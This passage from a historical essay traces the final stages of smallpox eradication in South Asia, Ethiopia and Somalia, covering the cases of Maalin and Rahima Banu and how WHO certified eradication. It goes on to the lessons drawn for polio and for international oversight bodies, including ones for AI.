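South Asia was much harder. Its population was dense and mobile, and smallpox persisted there although more people were immune than in Africa. Evidence from the region still favoured containment. Studies in Pakistan in 1966–67 found that outbreaks clustered, and a survey of a heavily infected Indian district never found more than 1 per cent of its villages infected at once. In West Java, Indonesia, three districts happened to try different methods. Bogor used containment alone, Bandung combined it with mass vaccination, and Tjirebon began with mass vaccination. According to Lane, the outcome convinced Indonesian officials that containment was superior, although he gives no case numbers.

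Containment as the West African teams had practised it made little difference in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. In Asia the programme had to list contacts by name and check that every villager had been vaccinated, which the West African teams had not done, and it had to find outbreaks much sooner. In autumn 1973 India's government and WHO began sending health workers from village to village, and later from house to house, in searches that lasted about a week and took place roughly every month. The first search, in October, found about 10,000 cases in the northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. At one point more than 150,000 people were searching in India, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, and they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. The programme also paid a reward for each confirmed case, raising it from 25 to 100 rupees as cases grew scarce.

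India recorded about 88,000 cases in 1973 and 188,000 in 1974. Better searching explains part of the increase, but there was also a severe epidemic, worst in Bihar, and more than 30,000 people died in 1974. To politicians, the new method seemed to have failed. Parker Small's review *Smallpox and House on Fire* (2011) describes how a health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination until a young health officer objected that when a house is on fire, people pour water on that house, not on the rest of the neighbourhood. Small thinks this argument saved the programme. The fall in cases over the following months, with fewer than 1,500 recorded in 1975, must have helped at least as much. The last case was in May. The patient, a homeless beggar, had spent four days on a railway platform while the station sold 4,500 tickets. Searchers followed the passengers across India and found no other case.

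Bangladesh had eliminated smallpox in 1970, when it was still East Pakistan. During the war of independence in 1971, about ten million people fled to India, where smallpox spread in a refugee camp near Calcutta. The refugees carried the disease home when the war ended, and Bangladesh recorded more than 10,000 cases every year from 1972 to 1975. In late 1974 the end of smallpox there seemed near, but floods and famine drove people into the cities, and early in 1975 the government cleared slums in Dhaka, scattering infected families across the country.

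Health workers in Bangladesh were at first unwilling to live in infected villages, so the programme hired villagers to guard patients, vaccinate their neighbours and look for new cases. The health workers eventually moved in, since they now had trained helpers who could also provide food and lodging. Members of the public reported 44 per cent of the last 119 outbreaks, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Bangladesh*, and an eight-year-old girl reported the final one. The patient was a small child named Rahima Banu, who fell ill in October 1975 with the world's last natural case of variola major.

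### Forced vaccination in South Asia

Containment teams vaccinated some people who had refused. The historian Paul Greenough collected evidence of this in *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995), much of it from Americans who took part. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist in Bangladesh, recalled teams breaking down locked doors and chasing people who ran. In Bihar, doctors and policemen raided the home of Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho people, at night. They pinned him to the ground and vaccinated him and his family.

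Participants have more often defended these acts than denied them. Music said that he and his colleagues could not let people die needlessly of smallpox. The account of the raid comes from Lawrence Brilliant, a WHO doctor who was there, and his wife Girija. They reported Singh's objection that only God could decide who fell ill, and presented the raid as a conflict between two sincere ideas of duty. A stronger argument than Music's is that a person who refused vaccination in an infected village could pass the disease to others. However, that justifies force only against people who had probably been in contact with a patient, and teams in South Asia were vaccinating everyone for kilometres around.

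These accounts show that WHO's own staff took part in forced vaccination, but not how often. Greenough also warned that the resentment it caused could damage later vaccination campaigns. That resentment was a risk to the smallpox programme too, because the searches depended on families' willingness to report their sick.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia was the last endemic country to join. For nearly three years its health ministry refused even to discuss a programme with visiting WHO staff, because the American adviser to its malaria campaign and his Ethiopian counterpart had persuaded the minister that a second eradication effort would ruin theirs. In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate agreed to a visit. Henderson and a colleague drafted a plan in two weeks. Without telling them, Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor and friend of Emperor Haile Selassie, showed the plan to the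 emperor. The emperor ordered the minister to support it, according to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, another chapter of the official history.

Work began in January 1971 with 39 field staff and six Land Rovers, in a country of 25 million people, more than half of whom lived over a day's walk from any road. The malaria campaign employed 8,000 people but would not help. When the smallpox staff asked to borrow some of its spare vehicles, the campaign moved the vehicles to a remote desert depot and replied that all were in use.

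Only variola minor, the milder form of smallpox, remained in Ethiopia, so the government had little reason to treat the disease as urgent. Many highlanders refused vaccination, sometimes violently, and preferred variolation, the older practice of infecting a healthy person with material from a patient's sores. But in parts of the south, villagers left notes along the trails asking the vaccinators to come. Civil war, famine and floods repeatedly interrupted the work.

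After the last cases in Asia, WHO could move money and experienced people to Ethiopia, where its spending rose from $0.7 million in 1974 to $4.1 million in 1976. The new revolutionary government also gave more help. Helicopters carried supervisors and searchers to the remaining outbreaks. Ethiopia's last known case, on 9 August 1976, was a three-year-old Somali nomad girl in the southern desert.

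### The epidemic in Somalia

For seven weeks nobody reported smallpox anywhere in the world, and WHO began planning an announcement. Then, on 27 September, the laboratory in Atlanta found smallpox-like virus in two specimens from Mogadishu, the Somali capital.

Somalia's vaccination coverage was much lower than its records suggested. By the end of 1974, its teams had reported almost 3.5 million vaccinations, roughly one for each inhabitant. But nomads made up half the population, and the plan was to vaccinate only those whom the teams happened to meet or found at water holes. Nobody checked the results properly until 1977. *Somalia and Djibouti*, the official history's chapter on the campaign, reports that it was clear by then that coverage had been at best 60–80 per cent among settled people and 10–20 per cent among nomads in the south.

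Between 1972 and early 1976 Somalia reported 38 smallpox cases imported from Ethiopia and only four people who had caught the disease from them. It claimed to have found most of the imported cases within three days of the rash appearing, when even experienced doctors struggled to recognise smallpox. Henderson's staff doubted the reports, and in February 1976 he warned that Somalia might suffer an epidemic, but they were busy elsewhere and did not go there to check.

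Somali health officials had been hiding smallpox cases since at least June 1976, and WHO's smallpox adviser in the country knew about them. Somalia was close to war with Ethiopia, and its government did not want Somalia to become the last infected country just as Ethiopia became free of the disease. It told WHO that the first patients had come from Ethiopia, so searchers spent six months looking in the Ethiopian desert for a source that was not there.

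In Mogadishu, WHO's epidemiologists could not at first visit patients' homes or question them in hospital. Smallpox patients went to two parts of the hospital, but officials reported the cases from only one. They registered 34 patients in 1976, while the unofficial register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. Late in 1976, in a speech accepting an American medical prize, WHO said that containment in Mogadishu had been "rapid and thorough" (Lasker Foundation, *World Health Organization*).

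WHO wanted to search the whole of southern Somalia and offered $350,000. The health minister demanded $2 million, which WHO's staff considered exorbitant and could not have paid. The government agreed to a search on WHO's terms only in January 1977. The search started in March, and WHO spent $2.2 million in Somalia that year. Searchers soon found smallpox across the south, although many villagers still denied having any. In one place where villagers denied it, Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese health worker employed by WHO, deliberately drove his car into deep mud. Four of the people who came to pull it out had smallpox.

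On 18 May the government declared an emergency. Canada, Sweden and Britain flew in vehicles and equipment, and by mid-June more than 3,000 Somali workers and 23 foreign epidemiologists were in the field. Cases peaked that month at 1,388. Teams walked through the scrub on crossing routes so that they could check on each other, and looked for smoke from morning camp fires.

Distant isolation camps had given families a reason to hide their sick. The programme therefore let many nomads with smallpox stay near their own group, inside rings of thorn bushes like those that protected animals at night. It paid the patients to remain there and their relatives to guard them. When the group moved on, a worker travelled with it.

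Containment alone was not enough here either. Mild smallpox could persist for three months or more in a band of fewer than 100 nomads, spreading slowly from one person to the next. In most areas, searchers therefore vaccinated everyone they met, and by September more than 90 per cent of people surveyed in the south had vaccination scars. Somalia recorded 3,229 cases in 1977, 13 of them fatal. The official history concludes that the epidemic "could and should have been prevented" and that WHO's neglect of Somalia was to blame as well as the concealment.

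### Ali Maow Maalin

On the night of 12 October 1977, a vehicle carrying two nomads with smallpox stopped at the hospital in the port of Merca to ask the way to the smallpox office. Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook, got in to guide the driver. The office was about 100 metres away, and he was with the patients for 15 minutes at most. Maalin had once worked as a vaccinator in the smallpox programme, but he had never been successfully vaccinated.

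Maalin fell ill on 22 October. The hospital admitted him with suspected malaria and let him walk about and receive visitors. When a rash appeared on 26 October, its doctors diagnosed chickenpox and sent him home. He soon guessed that he had smallpox but kept quiet because he feared the isolation camp. A nurse reported him on 30 October.

The hospital closed to new patients, and police guarded it day and night. In two weeks, teams vaccinated 54,777 people in a town of about 30,000, partly by stopping everyone on the roads and footpaths. Investigators identified 161 contacts, of whom 91 had met Maalin face to face and 70 others had been in the hospital at the same time as him. Twelve of the 91 had no vaccination scar. *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978), an early report in CDC's weekly bulletin, MMWR, put the number of contacts at 211. Health workers took the temperatures of the face-to-face contacts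 every day for 18 days. Five developed a fever, but none had a rash.

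## Which lessons carry over to other international bodies

### How WHO verified eradication

Nobody caught smallpox from Maalin, but WHO still had to convince the world that the disease was gone. Governments would save money only if they trusted the claim enough to stop vaccinating, and WHO's smallpox staff had an obvious interest in declaring success. They therefore devised certification, which left the judgement to outsiders. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history, explains how it worked.

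At least two years had to pass after a country's last known case before it could be certified free of smallpox. WHO's advisers had chosen that period in 1967 without much discussion, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, smallpox turned up after staff thought they had ended it, each time within 34 weeks. The country kept searching for cases during the two years. Its health ministry then wrote a report on how it had stopped the disease and how it would have noticed any further case.

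A commission of independent scientists spent up to four weeks testing that report. They could examine only a tiny share of the population, so they asked whether the country's own searches would have found smallpox if it had been there. They chose which villages and clinics to visit and could recommend more work if they were not satisfied. Each commission included one or two members from the countries most likely to import smallpox if the verdict was wrong.

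Several kinds of evidence could expose a missed outbreak. Variola major left lasting scars on the faces of about 70 per cent of survivors, so teams in 39 countries looked for scarred children and worked out when each had been ill. They found none who had fallen ill after the last reported case. In Somalia, where only 7 per cent of patients with variola minor kept such scars, workers instead collected specimens from people with chickenpox, since a system that found chickenpox would probably find smallpox too. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested almost 9,000 specimens from around the world in 1978 and 1979 and found no variola virus. WHO also offered $1,000 for a confirmed case. Nobody collected the money, but asking villagers whether they had heard of a reward was a good way to check that searchers had done their work.

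The first commission met in 1973, and 22 commissions eventually visited 63 countries. In 1978 WHO appointed a Global Commission to judge whether smallpox was gone worldwide. It accepted less evidence from countries at lower risk, in most cases just a signed statement. On 9 December 1979 its members signed a declaration that smallpox was gone, and on 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly unanimously accepted their conclusion. The Global Commission was not entirely independent, because its members included Henderson, who had by then left WHO, and P. N. Shrestha, who had directed Nepal's smallpox programme.

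### What the inspectors missed in China

Certification needed the consent of governments, and China withheld it for years. Chinese officials said that smallpox had ended there around 1960 and saw no reason for anyone to doubt them. *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the official history, reports that they declined to join the commissions and refused a visit in April 1978. Arita told them privately that he believed them but that other countries needed evidence. In July 1979 China let in Frank Fenner, the Australian virologist who chaired the Global Commission, and Joel Breman of WHO. Both left confident that China's reporting system would have detected any outbreak after 1960.

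There had in fact been several outbreaks. In the 1980s Jiang Yutu, a Chinese scientist who had travelled with Fenner and Breman, told WHO of 318 smallpox cases in northern China between 1962 and 1965. Vaccine had run short, and traditional doctors had gone back to variolation, using live virus kept in sealed jars with honey. Zhao Kai, one of the three scientists who wrote the report that Fenner and Breman reviewed, had investigated these outbreaks himself.

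The inspectors' verdict that China was free of smallpox was correct, because no case had occurred there for 14 years. But they reached it without learning what some of their hosts knew. Certification reliably showed whether smallpox was still spreading, but it was much less reliable for finding out whether a government had disclosed everything.

### Birmingham and the laboratory stocks

WHO's experts defined eradication as the end of human illness from the variola virus. They did not require the destruction of the virus, because nobody could check every laboratory freezer in the world. For information about laboratory stocks, WHO relied mainly on what governments and laboratories told it. It identified at least 76 laboratories that held the virus in the mid-1970s, and by July 1978 it had persuaded all but 14 to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

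The next month, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was experimenting with the virus. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the university, died. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like a case brought in from abroad because it did not come from a surviving chain of infection. This is why Maalin's is known as the last natural case rather than the last case.

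### Judging success by results

In *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (1987), Henderson gave most weight to setting measurable objectives and judging progress by them. He also stressed quality control, good staff and continuing research. *Lessons and Benefits* adds that it helps to have a special programme with its own money and to let each country design its own campaign.

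The Intensified Programme's objective was zero cases. Vaccination totals were a poor guide to progress, because in the early 1960s several countries reported vaccinating at least half their people every year while smallpox remained common. From 1974 the programme also set standards for its work. Staff were to discover 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and begin containment within 48 hours, and no new case was to appear more than 17 days after containment began. Later the programme added so many standards that its staff could not analyse all the data.

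One objection to measuring results is that people falsify the numbers they are judged by. In parts of India, local health officers hid cases because their superiors took a reported case as proof that they had vaccinated badly, and punished them with a transfer or in other ways. Cash rewards helped, because junior staff who wanted the money bypassed their officers to report cases. Rewards could do less in Somalia, where the government itself was hiding the disease. Measuring results therefore works only if somebody independent checks the figures and nobody is punished for reporting bad news.

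Few programmes have a target as clear as zero cases, and even those that could measure results often measure their activity instead. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which compares smallpox with malaria, argues that malaria programmes still tend to report how many bed nets they have delivered rather than whether malaria has fallen.

### The cost of a special programme

Critics objected most to the use of a special programme. In 1978 an international conference at Alma-Ata, in the Soviet Union, made primary health care for everyone the central aim of health policy. Henderson recalled in *Eradication*, in the late 1990s, that many planners then saw smallpox eradication as typical of the authoritarian, "top-down" campaigns they wanted to leave behind.

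The official history replies that clinics mainly treat people who come to them, whereas vaccination has to reach those who do not. Many health centres stored vaccine badly, and hospitals often spread smallpox because they did not isolate patients. It was also easier to supervise 10–25 vaccination teams than 100–250 health centres. Unlike the malaria campaign, the smallpox programme worked through existing health services and trained thousands of their staff. In many countries its teams also gave other vaccines. The Expanded Programme on Immunization, which the Assembly approved in 1974, grew out of this work. By 1990 it had nominally reached 80 per cent of the world's children with vaccines against six diseases.

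This is a good answer to the charge that the programme harmed health services in the long run, but it does not show what those services lost in the meantime. *Lessons and Benefits*, for example, does not quantify the work that Indian health staff left undone during the monthly searches.

Earmarked money mattered most at the start, when it showed governments and donors that WHO was serious. The programme managed without a reserved sum after WHO stopped setting one aside in 1972, but it needed some money that its staff could spend on anything. In West and Central Africa, American rules did not allow payment for petrol, vehicle repairs or the teams' daily allowances, so WHO paid for them. Donors seldom gave such unrestricted money. According to Henderson, cash gifts to WHO for smallpox totalled $79,500 from 1967 to 1973.

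### Staff, methods and research

*Lessons and Benefits* concludes that, besides managers, the programme needed epidemiologists who could work out why a campaign was failing. Governments would readily add hundreds of vaccinators but were reluctant to add one senior supervisor. One of the largest countries had only one professional in its national office until 1972. Henderson found that most countries already had competent people who lacked experience, and he wanted them to have more responsibility.

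The programme also gave countries more freedom than the malaria campaign had, which prescribed the same job descriptions everywhere and even the charts on office walls. This freedom let staff adapt to local conditions, but it also allowed bad practice to continue, so it worked best when WHO tested the results. A few countries kept using vaccine they knew was substandard, and for years nobody properly checked Somalia's vaccination records.

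Henderson thought that eradication would very probably have failed without research. Studies showed that the vaccine protected people for much longer than experts had believed, so revaccination mattered less. Other studies confirmed that no animal carried the virus. But Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with little new knowledge. Henderson and Klepac point out that these countries did so with reliable vaccine, before they had even set up surveillance and containment. Research mattered more in countries such as India, where the first methods failed. The planners could not have known where those methods would fail, so it was sensible to pay for research from the beginning.

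### Work before 1967 and outside Geneva

Most of these lessons come from people who ran the programme. Bhattacharya and Campani call the official history a diplomatic exercise, shaped by its authors' views and by negotiations with the governments it describes. They are more critical of accounts by CDC veterans, in which a few Americans work out the right method in West Africa and then teach it to everyone else.

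Some accounts give more credit to regional offices and national governments. WHO's office for the Americas began a campaign in 1950, and Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955 and Venezuela by 1956. India ran trial campaigns in one district of every state in 1960–61 before it started a national programme. East Pakistan also ran trials first, in two districts with 7.6 million people. Governments also had their own motives. The military regime that took power in Brazil in 1964 wanted international recognition, and a smallpox campaign offered some. In India, central and state governments kept control of the work, and foreign advisers struggled to dictate terms.

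This evidence is a useful correction, but it also shows why national campaigns needed an international one. Smallpox from Brazil reached Venezuela in 1962 and Peru in 1963, so both had to fight it again. India still reported most of the world's cases in 1967, five years after its national programme began. The main lesson for anyone designing a new international body is that Henderson's unit of ten people in Geneva would have achieved very little without the vaccinators, regional offices and national programmes that already existed.

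### Cooperation during the Cold War

People often cite smallpox eradication as proof that Cold War rivals could cooperate. Henderson told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that the United States and the Soviet Union had both "cooperated fully" at the peak of their rivalry. Good evidence supports much of this. The programme used American epidemiologists and Soviet vaccine, laboratories in both countries tested its specimens, and scientists from both sat on the Global Commission.

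But "fully" is too strong, because in 1966 the US and Soviet governments had both backed smaller budgets than the one that passed, and Henderson later described USAID as an unwilling contributor. Each government also had its own reasons to help. The Soviet Union wanted to stop imported cases. According to the history website Bunk, President Johnson's administration wanted to repair America's image in the developing world during the Vietnam War.

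Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up anything it valued, and their contributions were largely separate, so they did not need to trust each other much. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before he emigrated in 1992, said that the Soviet military was producing smallpox virus as a weapon during these same years. The programme is therefore good evidence that rivals can work against a common threat when both of them gain, but not that they will accept limits on their own power.

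### Polio and Henderson's doubts

*Lessons and Benefits* warns that smallpox eradication "cannot serve as a template" for campaigns against other diseases. In 1980, at a meeting called to choose the next disease to eradicate, Henderson and Fenner said there was no suitable candidate. The organisers of later meetings stopped inviting them. In 2013 Henderson made an exception only for guinea worm disease, a parasitic infection people catch from drinking water. The campaign against it was already 13 years past its target date.

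By then Henderson wanted four things in place before any new campaign: a thorough plan, a research programme, success in a large trial area, and firm commitment from a majority of countries with the resources to help. In 1966 smallpox clearly met only the third condition. He called the ten-year plan "little more than a theoretical hope", senior WHO staff tried to cut the research budget within two months, and the commitment depended on a two-vote margin. Strictly applied, his conditions would have ruled out the smallpox campaign. But he also believed that luck had rescued it several times, and by his count it was the only one of seven global eradication campaigns to succeed.

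The Assembly voted in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Henderson thought the decision "emotional", because it came without a plan or budget and polio was not among the 20 most serious diseases in most developing countries. Polio was also harder to eradicate than smallpox. Most infected people have no symptoms that would reveal the virus, which once circulated unnoticed in Sudan for up to five years. The oral vaccine must be refrigerated and given in several doses. The vaccine virus occasionally changes into a form that spreads and paralyses people. One such strain caused 278 confirmed cases in Nigeria between 2005 and 2009.

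The polio campaign's leaders extended its deadline in 2000, 2004, 2007 and 2010. In 2013 they announced another push, hoping to stop wild poliovirus by the end of 2015. Pakistan and Afghanistan still had cases in 2025. Even under the two-year rule used for smallpox, nobody could certify polio eradication before 2027.

The polio campaign uses several of the smallpox programme's methods and has had far more money. Its long delay suggests that good management contributed less to the end of smallpox than the visible rash and the stable, single-dose vaccine did. But poor management may explain part of the delay. *Lessons from the eradication campaigns* (Henderson, 1999) warned that polio managers had largely ignored research and that this could prove fatal. The methods did carry over to the Americas, which eliminated polio by 1991.

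### Beyond disease

The official history says that smallpox certification is not a model to copy, but suggests that three of its principles could help wherever one country's policy depends on conditions in another, as with chemical or nuclear contamination. An international organisation should arrange the assessment, respected scientists from different countries should carry it out critically, and they should publish their findings.

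Those principles could also suit the international bodies that people have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI), but much of the smallpox example would not. Many governments and companies profit from AI and compete to advance it, whereas none profited from smallpox. AI also has no agreed target as simple as zero cases. Its development is harder to observe, because developers train AI systems inside their own data centres, whereas any neighbour could see a smallpox patient's rash. Inspectors would face a problem closer to that of virus kept in laboratory freezers, where WHO had to rely on what the owners declared. They would need rights of access that WHO never had. The nearest precedent is China's decision to admit Fenner and Breman in 1979, but China gave up very little by admitting them.
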